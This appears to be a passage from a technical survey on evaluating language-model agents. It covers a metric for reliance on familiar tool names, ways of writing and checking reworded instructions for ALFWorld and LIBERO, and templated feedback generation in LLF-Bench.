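A low score after renaming doesn't show how strongly an agent prefers the old names. *Interface Reliance*, or IR, measures this by offering the agent both names for every tool, the original and a synonym, and counting which one it calls. Both do the same thing, so the agent loses nothing by using either. For task *k* out of *K*, let *o*ₖ be the number of calls by the original name and *s*ₖ the number by the synonym:

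IR = exp( (1/*K*) Σₖ log[ (*o*ₖ + α) / (*s*ₖ + α) ] )

The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent uses the original name about three times as often in a typical task. Averaging logarithms keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. Suppose an agent calls a tool once in one task, using the synonym, and twenty times in another, always using the original name. The ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost entirely because of the longer task, whereas the IR is about 3.2.

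An agent may also pick whichever name comes first in the prompt. The paper controls for this by *counterbalancing*, which means running the whole test twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms first, and combining the results. If an agent always uses the name listed first and makes ten calls per task, its IR would be 11 in one run and 1/11 in the other. The combined value is 1, which correctly shows no preference for either set of names. The main text averages the call counts before taking the ratio, while the appendix averages the logarithms of the two IRs. These methods can disagree when the runs differ in length, so anyone who reports an IR should state which one they used.

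The clearest evidence that fine-tuning causes the preference comes from comparing the same models before and after it. These are the results on ALFWorld in AgentGymPlus:

| Model | IR before | IR after | Calls by a rejected old name, per task, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 0.99 | 4.37 | 0.01 | 5.51 |
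| Gemma3, 12 billion | 0.99 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.76 |

The last two columns come from the synonym version, in which the old names no longer work. All four models moved in the same direction, though the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 hardly changed. Scores followed a similar pattern on SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, where the four fine-tuned models lost 21 to 31 points on average under the two rewrites. The seven models without this training ranged from a loss of 7 to a gain of 9.

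IR and the score difference can give conflicting results. AgentLM-13b has an IR of exactly 1.00 on WebShop, where its score collapsed. One possible reason is that the formula also gives 1 for a task in which the agent makes no valid call under either name. An agent may also favour an old name but switch without trouble when the old name stops working. Evaluators therefore need the score under new names to know how much renaming lowers an agent's score, and can use IR to help explain the change.

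### How the dependence changes during training

To test how reliance on names changes during training, the paper trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the AgentLM recordings for eight passes and tested it after each one. On the database task, early training raised the score with original names, lowered it with new names, and increased IR. Later, the score with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker on a task of operating a computer by typed commands, and appeared mainly with symbols. On SciWorld, two models kept a large gap between the scores with original and new names through all eight passes.

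Developers often keep whichever saved version of a model scores best on the benchmark. If they had stopped training during the early phase of the database task, they would have chosen a version from a period when performance with new tool names was declining. Testing each saved version with both the original and new tool names avoids this.

Not every environment produced the problem. The paper suggests that models learn what tools mean when there are few tools and many recordings, and fall back on memorised names when there are many tools and few recordings. SciWorld, with 26 renamed commands, and an SQL environment with a single call format both fit this explanation. WebShop does not fit well, because it has only two commands and still produced one of the worst collapses. The conference abstract is suitably cautious in saying that fine-tuning on a task's recorded runs "can amplify" reliance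 on familiar names, and does so in several of the environments.

### Whether new names make the task harder

The comparison assumes that renaming does not itself make the tasks harder. Models that had not been fine-tuned on the recordings provide a check on this assumption, and some of their scores also fell sharply. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.25 on WebShop when symbols replaced the names, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 21.5 to 6.9 on the operating-system task.

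Chance does not explain these drops. *AgentBench* (2023) lists 144 tasks in the operating-system test, so GPT-4o-mini's scores correspond to 31 and 10 successes. The difference of about 15 points is more than three times its standard error. AgentLM-70b's database scores fit 126, 6 and 40 successes out of 300. The PIPE paper lists 200 tasks for WebShop, but the scores look more like those from *AgentBench*'s 80-task development set, where a score of 1.25 would mean one fully correct purchase. Even with 80 tasks, the standard error of one score is below six points.

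Some other environments are much smaller. AgentGym's weather task has 20 questions, and its version of the word game Wordle has 25 games. Two score changes on these tasks mean little because each reflects only three questions or games. One fine-tuned model fell from 60 to 45 on weather with symbols, and one model without fine-tuning rose from 88 to 100 on Wordle.

GPT-4o-mini's loss still shows dependence on wording, but that dependence may come from general naming conventions rather than training on the benchmark. The operating-system task renames "bash", the usual label for a block of shell commands, and models have seen that label in vast amounts of ordinary text. When GPT-3.5-turbo could choose between old and new names on this task, it used the old ones 2.7 times as often, compared with 1.4 times for AgentLM-13b. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rejected label "sql" about once per question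 in the SQL environment.

GPT-5-mini's collapse is harder to explain, since such a model can easily remember which of two symbols means "search". In AgentGym's version of the store, no model without fine-tuning lost more than 15 points with the same two symbols. The cause may be how the AgentBench version presents or parses the commands. An evaluator who sees a result like this should read the failed runs before drawing conclusions about the model.

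Tajdini and colleagues estimated the added difficulty under simpler conditions. On 2,501 questions that each require the right tool calls in a single turn, they replaced every tool and parameter name with a neutral identifier and kept the descriptions. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 63.7% to 61.5%, and a newer 4-billion-parameter one from 84.2% to 82.0%. These agents had a full description of each tool and only had to choose once, so the drop of about two points could well be larger in a long game with thirteen coded commands.

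Subtracting the original model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss gives the part due to training. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points before Tajdini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to call tools, and 2.6 points afterwards, so the training accounts for only 0.4 points. The subtraction fails when the original model's score is too low to fall far. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, from which Zeng and colleagues made AgentLM-70b, scored only 13% on the database task in *AgentBench*, so it could not have matched a loss of 40 points.

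### The same brittleness in AgentRefine

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness a year earlier with smaller changes. They rewrote ALFWorld's command descriptions in four ways that kept their meaning, in one case replacing "with" by "using". Two of the models they tested, Agent-FLAN and a model trained on AgentGym's recordings, had learned from recorded ALFWorld runs. Their own model, AgentRefine, had learned from runs in many invented settings, in which the agent makes mistakes and corrects them.

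| Model | Trained on ALFWorld runs | Original | "using" for "with" | Average of the four rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 67.2% | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| AgentGym model | Yes | 61.9% | 29.1% | 37.5% |
| AgentRefine | No | 44.8% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | No | 22.4% | 23.1% | 20.9% |

The scores are consistent with 134 episodes, so Agent-FLAN lost about 61 of its 90 successes when one preposition changed. The general-purpose Llama model's score barely changed, which suggests that the new wording was not inherently harder. AgentRefine was 22 points behind Agent-FLAN with the original commands but 12 points ahead on average with the rewritten ones.

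Fu and colleagues report slightly different averages because they include the original score and a fifth condition, in which they retrained the models without any ALFWorld recordings. In that condition, Agent-FLAN completed 1.5% of the tasks and the AgentGym model 5.9%. Training on the recordings had therefore added about 66 and 56 points with the original commands, and both models kept a little more than half of that gain with the rewritten ones.

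## Writing paraphrases and checking that they keep the task the same

Renaming tools cannot change the task, because a program can translate each new name back to the old one. Reworded instructions have no such safeguard, so an evaluator who rewords "put some book on sidetable" has to judge whether the new sentence describes the same task. If the evaluator is wrong, a change in the agent's score caused by the changed task will look like sensitivity to wording.

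Recent benchmarks for household agents and robots suggest this procedure:

1. List what every paraphrase must preserve: the objects, their attributes and number, the spatial relations, the goal and any constraints.
2. Choose which kinds of rewording to test.
3. Generate several candidates of each kind.
4. Remove candidates that change the task.
5. Have people audit a sample of the rest.
6. Set some phrasings aside for the final test before anyone trains or tunes on the others.

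### What a paraphrase must preserve

The success check is a good starting point for the list. If the game counts two objects on the shelf, the paraphrase has to keep the word "two". Kim and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for ALFWorld-Para, their reworded version of ALFWorld. A paraphrase may replace "heat" with "warm", but not with "cook" or "microwave", because those words specify a method and the original doesn't. It also may not change "in" or "on" to "near", or turn looking at an object under a lamp into putting it there.

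A paraphrase must also leave open any details that the original leaves open. Li and colleagues told the language model that wrote their robot instructions not to add a speed, a gripper or an order of steps, and not to clarify anything vague. If the original wording is just "the bowl", the paraphrase can't specify which bowl, because that would make the task easier.

### Varying the action and the object separately

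*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewords the ten instructions of LIBERO-Goal, a group of LIBERO tasks. These tasks all start from the same scene, so the robot can tell which task to do only from the instruction. The paper varies the wording of the action and the wording of the object independently.

The benchmark's kinds of rewording come from a 2018 typology of 26 ways to paraphrase a sentence and Susan Ervin-Tripp's 1976 study of how Americans phrase requests, which has six types. Thirteen of the 32 types suited robot commands. The excluded types include changes of word form, because replacing "bowl" with "bowls" changes the number of objects, and deletions, because they often remove something essential from a short command. These exclusions keep the task the same, but real users do leave words out, and the benchmark doesn't test how a robot handles such commands.

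Three of the thirteen paraphrase types apply to objects and ten to actions. Each type is used alone, and each object type is also paired with every action type, giving 3 + 10 + 30 = 43 combinations. The benchmark contains 4,092 paraphrases, roughly a hundred per combination.

ALFWorld-Para, which has the same first author, adapts this scheme. LIBERO-Para separates synonyms that are fixed by convention from those that depend on context. For simple nouns like "book" and "mug" the two lists largely overlapped, so Kim and colleagues merged them. That left two object types and nine action types, shown here for "put a book in sidetable":

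| Part reworded | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Added word | "directly put a book in the sidetable" |
| Action | Synonym | "set a book in the sidetable" |
| Action | Two joined clauses | "grasp a book and put it in the sidetable" |
| Action | Subordinate clause | "having found a book, put it in the sidetable" |
| Action | Statement of need | "I want a book inside the sidetable" |
| Action | Polite request | "could you put a book in the sidetable?" |
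| Action | Request for permission | "may I get a book moved into the sidetable?" |
| Action | Question | "is the book in the sidetable yet?" |
| Action | Hint | "the sidetable is currently missing a book" |
| Object | Added word | "put a hardcover book in the accent side table" |
| Object | Synonym | "put a novel in the end table" |

Each object type also combines with each action type, which gives 18 more types. For example, combining the question with the object synonym produces "is the novel in the end table yet?". This makes 2 + 9 + 18 = 29 types in total. The benchmark has one paraphrase of each type for each of 226 goals, which gives 226 × 29 = 6,554 instructions.

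The scheme needs instructions that divide neatly into an action and its objects. Kim and colleagues consider WebShop unsuitable because its shopping requests are free text. When they built a similar set from the science game ScienceWorld, they dropped tasks with targets such as "unknown substance B" because such labels have no synonyms.

### Templates, rules and language models

An evaluator can write paraphrases by hand, produce them with substitution rules, or ask a language model for them.

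| Method | Cost | Variety | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Hours of work for each set | Limited by the writers' own habits | Small additions, such as a helpful hint |
| Substitution rules | Almost nothing once written | Narrow and predictable | Bad grammar, or a word that does not fit the context |
| Language model | A fraction of a cent per sentence | Wide | Fluent sentences that quietly change the task |

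Li and colleagues had a language model write ten candidate paraphrases in each of five styles for each of 40 LIBERO tasks, about 2,000 sentences. Writing them cost $3.22, and checking them with a second model brought the total to $7.25. At that price, an evaluator can afford to discard every doubtful candidate.

A language model is not always the best choice for writing paraphrases. One of the five styles was supposed to imitate a hurried typist by adding typos, odd capitals or dropped articles and leaving the other words alone, but the model sometimes reworded the sentence too. One result misspells "ramekin" but also turns the command into "what i want is the black bowl…". A few lines of code that swap or delete letters would have tested typos alone.

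ALFWorld-Para combines a language model with rules. ALFWorld has only twelve instruction templates, so Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword them with the slots empty and, separately, find new names for the objects. A program then put the names into the slots. Filling slots this way can produce errors like "put a apple" or "find two spray bottle", and rules for repairing them tend to fail on irregular words. To avoid this, the model supplied each name in four forms, such as "knife", "a knife", "the knife" and "knives", and each slot specifies which form it needs.

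This also makes checking easier. With one rewording per template and action type, there would be 12 × 9 = 108 sentence frames to read. The 65 names of objects, furniture and lamps would need two synonyms each, or 130 in all. A person could read those 238 pieces in an afternoon, but not 6,554 full sentences. However, a single faulty synonym for "pot" can turn up in ten of the 29 versions of every instruction that mentions a pot.

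### Filtering with a second model

Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to write candidate paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 5 to judge them. The judge saw only the original instruction and the candidate. They told it to accept a pair only if a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing in every situation, and to reject any candidate that added a constraint or resolved an ambiguity in the original.

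Each candidate also had to pass an *embedding-similarity floor*. An embedding model turned the original instruction and the candidate into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them had to be above 0.55. The floor accounted for only three of the 118 rejections, and the judge for the other 115. The judge rejected one candidate that replaced careful placement with "drop", even though its similarity was 0.93. Embeddings mostly measure whether two sentences are about the same things, and a paraphrase can mention all the same objects but change the task. Raising the floor to 0.95 would not have helped, because it would also have rejected acceptable paraphrases. Those accepted in the most conversational style averaged only 0.81.

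For each task and style, Li and colleagues chose seven accepted candidates that differed as much as possible, by repeatedly adding the candidate farthest from those already chosen. This avoids seven near-copies of one sentence, but it may also favour mistakes, since a paraphrase that changes the task is likely to be far from the others.

Li and colleagues kept the conversational style out of all training and used it as the *held-out* set. Its sentences have polite openings and filler that the other styles lack, so it tests a different way of speaking as well as different sentences. Li and colleagues also saved every verdict and similarity score, along with a fingerprint of the prompts, so others can trace how each sentence got into the test. All the sentences come from one company's models, and Li and colleagues regard phrasings written by people as a stronger test.

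The judge could not see the scene, so it could miss that a new word fit two objects. The checking prompt in LIBERO-Para listed the objects in the scene and gave "dish" as a word to reject, because it could mean the plate or the bowl. "Cupboard" was acceptable for "cabinet" because nothing else in the scene could be a cupboard.

### An audit that rejected a third of the paraphrases

To check their filter, a member of Li's team read all 240 paraphrases that the robots had received, each alongside its original. The reader knew the study's hypotheses but not which style or task group each pair came from. For each pair, the reader judged whether a robot doing exactly what the original asked would also have done exactly what the paraphrase asked. 78 of the 240 pairs (32%) failed this test, although the automatic judge had accepted all of them.

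The reader recorded no reasons, so it is hard to say what went wrong, but one published example suggests a possible cause. The original instruction refers to a bowl "between the plate and the ramekin", and the held-out version describes it as "wedged" there. A strict reader could object that "wedged" adds a tight fit, though most people would still fetch the same bowl.

An error rate this high could in principle explain a large paraphrase gap. Suppose a share *e* of the paraphrases change the task, and the agent would have the same success rate *S*(*w*₀) on both groups of tasks with the original wording. Then

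paraphrase gap = (1 − *e*) × gap on good paraphrases + *e* × gap on faulty ones

The gap on the faulty paraphrases can't exceed *S*(*w*₀), so they contribute at most *e* × *S*(*w*₀). Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Spatial, the group of tasks with two identical bowls. It succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the original wording, and its success rate fell by 38 points with paraphrases. About 43% of the paraphrased episodes used wording that the reader had rejected, so faulty paraphrases could have accounted for up to 37 of the 38 points (0.43 × 85.6 ≈ 37).

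Li and colleagues recalculated the gap using only the episodes whose paraphrase the reader had accepted, and it was still 35.7 points. On LIBERO-Goal it fell from 36.8 to 31.8. Every recalculated gap, for all the models and task groups, lay within the original 95% confidence interval. This consistency check, as Li and colleagues call it, is good evidence that the losses are real. However, the intervals are wide, about seven points either way for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, and the accepted episodes are a subset of the originals, so some agreement was likely anyway.

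OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the rejected paraphrases in LIBERO-Goal, as one would expect if some of them described a different task.

### Why other audits found far fewer errors

The two benchmarks with separate action and object wording also had people check a sample, and their results look much better. The difference is partly due to the question the readers answered and how many of them had to agree.

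| Paraphrases | Pairs | Readers | Question | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Para | 205 | 15 | Would it lead to the same successful behaviour in this scene? | 0.5% by majority, 10.7% if twelve must accept |
| ALFWorld-Para | 328 | 3 | Is it consistent with wanting the agent to do the same thing? | 1.2% by majority, 11.9% if all must accept |
| Li and colleagues | 240 | 1 | Would doing exactly the original also be doing exactly the paraphrase? | 32.5% |

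Majority voting hides a lot of disagreement. A stricter rule raises the share of paraphrases rejected nearly tenfold for ALFWorld-Para and more than twentyfold for LIBERO-Para. Anyone who reports a benchmark as "99% valid" should therefore state how many people had to agree.

Errors can also cluster in one kind of paraphrase, which an overall rate doesn't show. For ALFWorld-Para, Kim and colleagues rechecked the 39 pairs on which their readers had disagreed and counted nine as flawed, or 2.7% of the sample. All nine came from replacing words, and the examples they give are all object synonyms. Ten of the 29 types, or about 113 of the sampled pairs, contain an object synonym, so the error rate for synonyms is probably closer to 8%. By the formula above, that could widen the gap on those types by as much as eight points, but the actual losses there are several times larger.

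### How reliable automatic judges are

Earlier work on paraphrase detection shows how much an automatic judge depends on its prompt. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 whether pairs of sentences matched, using three descriptions of "matching". They averaged the errors over several datasets, each containing only paraphrases or only non-paraphrases.

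| Description in the prompt | Non-paraphrases accepted | True paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% |

The judge's answers thus also depended on wording. With all three descriptions, it answered that "The disaster saddened the girl" did not match the passive version of the same sentence. On 338 pairs that were very close in meaning, it was wrong 38 to 56% of the time. Only 109 of those pairs were true paraphrases, so always answering "no" would have been wrong 32% of the time. People found these pairs difficult too, and an expert in semantics and a student disagreed on 56 of them before discussion.

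That model was small even in 2024, and current models are far better. But Li and colleagues used a much stronger model with detailed rules, and their human reader still rejected a third of what it accepted. Some of that disagreement probably comes from different standards, which a better model would not remove.

When building a test, it is safer to use a judge that rejects too many paraphrases than one that accepts too many, because replacing a lost paraphrase costs less than a cent, while a faulty one distorts the result. However, a strict judge may remove the most heavily restructured sentences and leave only mild rewordings. An evaluator can check for this by comparing acceptance rates across the kinds of rewording. In Li and colleagues' set, the rates ranged from 91% for restructured sentences to 98% for typos, so the filter favoured mild rewordings only slightly.

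### Hard cases

Taken literally, "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" asks for information, and an agent that walks over, looks and stops has done what was asked. But people often use such questions as requests, an agent in ALFWorld can only act, not reply, and the wrapper prompt usually introduces the sentence as the agent's task. Readers still disagree about these cases. For LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues found that the 22 pairs with the weakest support were mostly indirect requests of this kind. In ScienceWorld, one reader objected that "It remains a mystery whether the paper clip is electrically conductive" doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

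Some indirect requests also lose information. An example in the LIBERO-Para generation prompt turns an instruction to place a bowl on the stove into "Is the bowl still sitting on the counter?", which doesn't mention the stove. In a scene where other tasks put the same bowl on a plate or a cabinet, no robot could infer the destination from this question. The ALFWorld question about the book at least keeps both the object and the destination.

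Replacing "book" with "novel" narrows the instruction, because not every book is a novel. ALFWorld-Para allows narrower terms like this but forbids broader ones, such as "fruit" for "apple", because they might also fit something else in the room. LIBERO-Para allows some broader terms, including "container" for "bowl". Whether narrower or broader terms are safer depends on the scene. ALFWorld describes the object only as "book 3", so nothing contradicts "novel". But a robot with a camera could see that an apple is red and reasonably conclude that it is not the "granny smith" it was told to fetch.

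Even an allowed synonym can refer to the wrong object. One of the nine flawed pairs replaced "pot" with "saucepan", although ALFWorld also has an object called "pan". In the generation prompt, "tumbler" is a recommended synonym for "mug", but ALFWorld also has cups, and a tumbler is arguably more like a cup.

A paraphrase can keep the goal the same but leave the agent less to infer. ALFWorld's "put a hot apple in the fridge" requires the agent to work out that it must first heat the apple. ALFWorld-Para allows the paraphrase with two joined clauses to state that step, as in "heat an apple and put it in the fridge." If the clearer wording raises the success rate by ten points and the unfamiliar phrasing lowers it by ten, the paraphrase gap is zero and the evaluator misses the agent's dependence on wording. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the paraphrase with an original that already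 names both steps, such as ALFWorld's template "heat some apple and put it in fridge."

### Whether the agent or the paraphrase is at fault

A drop in performance is most clearly the agent's fault when all readers accept the paraphrase and only one object in the scene fits it. People say "novel" when they mean a book, and a useful household agent has to cope with that. To check whether the models knew the words, Kim and colleagues also gave each model a synonym and a list of all 82 names in ALFWorld, and asked which name the synonym referred to. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, so unfamiliar vocabulary can explain only part of their failures.

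The two instructions do not give the agent quite the same information. When the instruction uses "book", the agent can take the first object with that label. When it uses "novel", an unopened drawer might contain something labelled "novel", so searching first is reasonable, but it uses up some of the fifty steps. A careful agent might lose a few episodes for that reason alone. This does not explain why an agent would search everywhere, find no "novel" and never go back for the book. Reading failed runs, or repeating them with a higher step limit, would help separate these two kinds of failure.

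A paraphrase is faulty if it omits where an object should go or describes two objects equally well. To catch this before the test, an evaluator can show people the scene and the paraphrase, without the original instruction, and ask which object should go where. If they can't answer, the agent's failure on that paraphrase shouldn't count against it. This check is more direct than asking people whether the paraphrase and the original mean the same thing, because someone who has seen the original may fill in what the paraphrase leaves out.

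Paraphrases that readers disagree about are harder to handle. Kim and colleagues kept theirs in ALFWorld-Para, including "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg, to test whether agents understand rare but genuine synonyms. Removing every disputed paraphrase would leave only easy ones. But an agent that fails on "cackleberry" may have a limited vocabulary rather than depend on the benchmark's wording. Reporting the success rate on disputed paraphrases separately keeps the difficult cases in the test but out of the main result.

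## Generating feedback and reward text by procedure

An evaluator can write and check reworded instructions before a test starts. Feedback is harder to prepare because it depends on what the agent has just done, and nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. One solution is a program that determines facts about the agent's last action and puts them into words. LLF-Bench (Learning from Language Feedback Benchmark) combined such programs with varied wording in December 2023.

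### Eight problem sets with a hidden reward

Cheng and colleagues chose problems that differ in length and in the kind of action they require:

| Problem set | What the agent does | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Chooses among actions with unknown payoffs | 1 |
| Poem | Writes a poem with a set number of lines and syllables | 1 |
| Movie recommendation | Suggests films or shows that fit a user's preferences | 1 |
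| Optimisation | Looks for the input that gives a function its lowest value | 10 |
| Gridworld | Walks from room to room to find a treasure | 20 |
| Meta-World | Moves objects with a simulated robot arm | 30 |
| Parking | Steers a car into a space without hitting anything | 100 |
| ALFWorld | Does household tasks in a text game | 100 |

The environment supplies an instruction that, by default, contains the goal, the meaning of the actions and the expected reply format. In the bandit and gridworld sets, an evaluator can also choose a complete instruction, which has enough information to work out the best behaviour. The evaluator can then compare an agent that has to learn from feedback with one that has this information from the start.

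After each action, the program returns a numeric reward and the text in the same function call. Cheng and colleagues ask experimenters to use the number only for scoring and not to show it to the agent. The score then doesn't depend on how the environment phrases anything. Nothing enforces this rule, so a careless experimenter could pass both the reward and the text to the agent.

Cheng and colleagues designed the tasks so that a person could tell from the instruction and the observations when a task is complete, but not how best to complete it. The agent has to learn this from feedback.

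### Five kinds of feedback

LLF-Bench's categories come from education research on how teachers comment on students' work. Here are invented examples for an agent in the gridworld that has just gone north:

| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward in words | "You received a reward of 0." |
| Explanation of a good action | "Going north was right, because it brought you closer to the treasure." |
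| Explanation of a bad action | "Going north was a mistake, because it took you away from the treasure." |
| Suggestion of what to do | "Go through the east door next." |
| Suggestion of what to avoid | "Do not go through the west door next." |

By default, the agent gets every kind of feedback that the problem set supports and fits the situation. An evaluator can instead select particular kinds or have the program pick a random subset at each step. The parking set includes no suggestions, and Meta-World includes none about what to avoid.

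### From a gradient to a sentence

In the optimisation set, the agent proposes numbers and tries to make a function's value as low as possible. The program bases its advice on the *gradient*, which shows whether the value rises or falls as each input increases, and how fast. The program then compares the gradient with how the agent changed its guess.

The Rosenbrock function, one of the eight in the set, shows how this can work:

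*f*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)² + 100(*y* − *x*²)²

1. The agent guesses (0, 0), where the function's value is 1, and then (0.5, 0), where it is 6.5.
2. The program computes the gradient at the new guess, which is (49, −50). Increasing *x* would raise the value, and increasing *y* would lower it.
3. It compares this with the agent's move. The agent increased *x* and left *y* alone, so it moved in a bad direction.
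4. It fills in a template for each kind of feedback, such as "Increasing *x* was a mistake" and "Try a smaller *x* and a larger *y*".

This advice is correct for a small step, but the function's minimum is at (1, 1), so reducing *x* moves the agent further from the solution along that axis. A program can apply its rule perfectly and still give poor long-run advice. Anyone building a generator should therefore test whether a simple agent succeeds by following its advice literally.

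### From an optimal path to a sentence

The ALFWorld generator uses an optimal sequence of actions for the episode, the reward for the last action and the list of valid commands. Cheng and colleagues name these ingredients without spelling out every rule for combining them. For the task "put some book on sidetable", the optimal path might be to go to dining table 1, take book 3, go to side table 1 and put the book down. If the agent starts with "go to drawer 1" instead, a generator could proceed as follows:

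1. Look up the command that the path has at this point, which is "go to diningtable 1".
2. Compare it with the agent's command. They differ, so choose an explanation of a bad action.
3. Check that "go to diningtable 1" is still a valid command, and use it as the suggestion.
4. Pick a valid command that is not on the path, such as "open drawer 1", as the thing to avoid.
5. Put the reward into words, choose a template for each message and fill in the slots.

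The check in step 3 matters because the agent may have left the path. "Take book 3 from diningtable 1" would be useless advice to an agent standing at a drawer.

A generator that stores only one path can also reject good actions. The room in this episode has two side tables, and the task accepts either. If the path ends at side table 1 and the agent carries the book to side table 2, a simple comparison with the path would label a correct move as a mistake. The program needs to accept every action that leads to the goal as quickly as the stored one, or at least avoid criticising an action just because it is off the stored path.

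The suggestion from step 3 could appear in any of these wordings:

- "Your next action should be: go to diningtable 1."
- "It would help to go to diningtable 1 now."
- "Try the command go to diningtable 1."

Only the wording around the command changes, so an agent that searches each message for a valid command and copies it would do equally well with all three. Suggestions of what to avoid make this trick less reliable, because "It would be a bad idea to open drawer 1 now" also contains a valid command. An agent that gets both kinds of suggestion has to read enough of the sentence to tell advice from warning.

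### Changing the world along with the words

Each instruction and each kind of feedback in LLF-Bench has about 4 to 20 templates. Cheng and colleagues selected them by hand, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 supplying some of the wordings. The program picks one at random each time. An evaluator can make these choices repeatable by setting a *seed*, the number that starts the random generator. Two agents tested with the same seed can start from the same wording, but their feedback will differ once they act differently.

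Because rewording does not stop an agent from using a memorised solution, LLF-Bench also changes many of the tasks. In the bandit set, it shuffles the actions at the start of each attempt, so an agent that has memorised the best of ten actions would be right only about one time in ten. In the gridworld, it changes which rooms connect, and in the movie set, it draws a new user with new preferences.

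Some tasks do not change in this way. Any haiku with lines of five, seven and five syllables meets the haiku task's constraints, so an agent could hand in the same memorised poem every time. The poem set allows an evaluator to prevent this by requiring a different syllable pattern in each attempt.

A new environment should use separate seeds for the wording and the world. If one seed controls both, a lower score under a new seed could be due to unfamiliar sentences or to a longer route to the treasure.

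### Feedback written by a language model

The main alternative is to have a language model read the agent's last action and comment on it, as in MINT, another benchmark from 2023. Cheng and colleagues object that this costs more, makes results vary more between runs and doesn't easily capture the range of ways people give feedback.

| | Program with templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Almost nothing per message once the program exists | One model call per message, or 5,000 for 100 episodes of fifty steps |
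| Repeatability | The same seed and actions produce the same text | The text can change between runs and between model versions |
| Variety | Limited to the templates | Wide, but often in one model's style |
| Typical error | The same flaw every time, such as rejecting the second side table | An occasional false comment or accidental hint |

The price of model-generated feedback matters most in training, when an agent may need feedback on hundreds of thousands of actions. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, found it too slow and expensive to call a large model at every step. Instead, they had GPT-4 judge once which actions in a set of recorded runs were productive, and trained a small model to reproduce those judgements. The small model's feedback improved agents in ALFWorld and two other environments. But the small model can reproduce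 GPT-4's mistakes, and it still has to infer facts that a program with access to the game's state can look up.

When a test has a known state and goal, a good compromise is to have a program determine the content of the feedback and to use a language model only before the test, to write more templates. A person can then check the templates once, and running the test requires no model calls for feedback.

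### How long twenty templates last

Twenty wordings are a lot for a developer who tunes a prompt to one sentence, but few for an agent that trains in the environment. If an agent has already seen *k* of 20 equally likely templates, the chance that the next message uses a new one is (20 − *k*)/20, so the average wait for a new one is 20/(20 − *k*) messages. Adding up these waits from *k* = 0 to *k* = 19 gives

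20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72

An agent sees ten of the 20 templates after about 13 messages on average, and all 20 after about 72. With four templates, it sees all of them after about eight.

An ALFWorld episode in LLF-Bench can last 100 steps, so an agent could see every template for one kind of feedback in a single long episode. The instruction changes only between episodes, so seeing all 20 of its wordings takes about 72 episodes. Both take far fewer steps than the 500,000 that Aissi and colleagues used for training. In a run of that length, with one suggestion per step, an agent would see each of the 20 suggestion templates about 25,000 times.

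An agent can learn each feedback sentence separately, so combining different kinds of feedback adds less variety than it seems to. If there are five kinds of feedback with 20 templates each, a step that shows four of them has 160,000 possible combinations, but the agent has only 100 templates to learn in total.

The templates protect better against prompt hacking, because a rule that reacts to one exact string would match only one message in twenty. Cheng and colleagues claim only that sampling the wording makes prompt hacking harder. This is reasonable, since the templates are in the public code and a determined developer could write a prompt that covers them all. An evaluator who wants to test trained agents should keep some templates out of training, as Li and colleagues did with their conversational paraphrases.

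### When feedback gives away the answer

In ALFWorld, a suggestion taken from the optimal path is the next correct command. An agent that copies each suggestion will complete the task without reading the instruction or planning, so its score mostly measures its ability to find a command in a sentence.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this in the notes with their code. They call results with all kinds of feedback a "skyline", because this feedback usually contains everything needed for a nearly optimal solution. For their "baseline" results, the agent gets the verbal reward and the explanations but neither kind of suggestion. The baseline is the better measure of whether an agent can learn from its mistakes.

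Three of LLF-Bench's five authors later worked with others on a theory of how much easier each kind of feedback makes a problem (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, first released in 2025). In the theory, an agent never sees its reward. It starts with many hypotheses about how the environment works and rules out those that contradict the feedback. They measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which all the earlier feedback still leaves the reward of the next attempt uncertain.

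In one example, the agent has to find a hidden sequence of *L* steps, with *n* options for each. The last column gives the value of each growth rate for *L* = 4 and *n* = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | How difficulty grows | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is correct | *n*ᴸ | 10,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | *n* × *L* | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | *L* | 4 |
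| The whole correct sequence | Constant | 1 |

An agent that learns only whether it succeeded may have to try every sequence. If it also learns where the first mistake is, it can fix one step at a time, with up to ten tries for each. If it is given the correct step, it doesn't need to search. So two agents' scores are comparable only if both received the same kinds of feedback. A new template for an error message can make a task much easier if it happens to mention where the error is.

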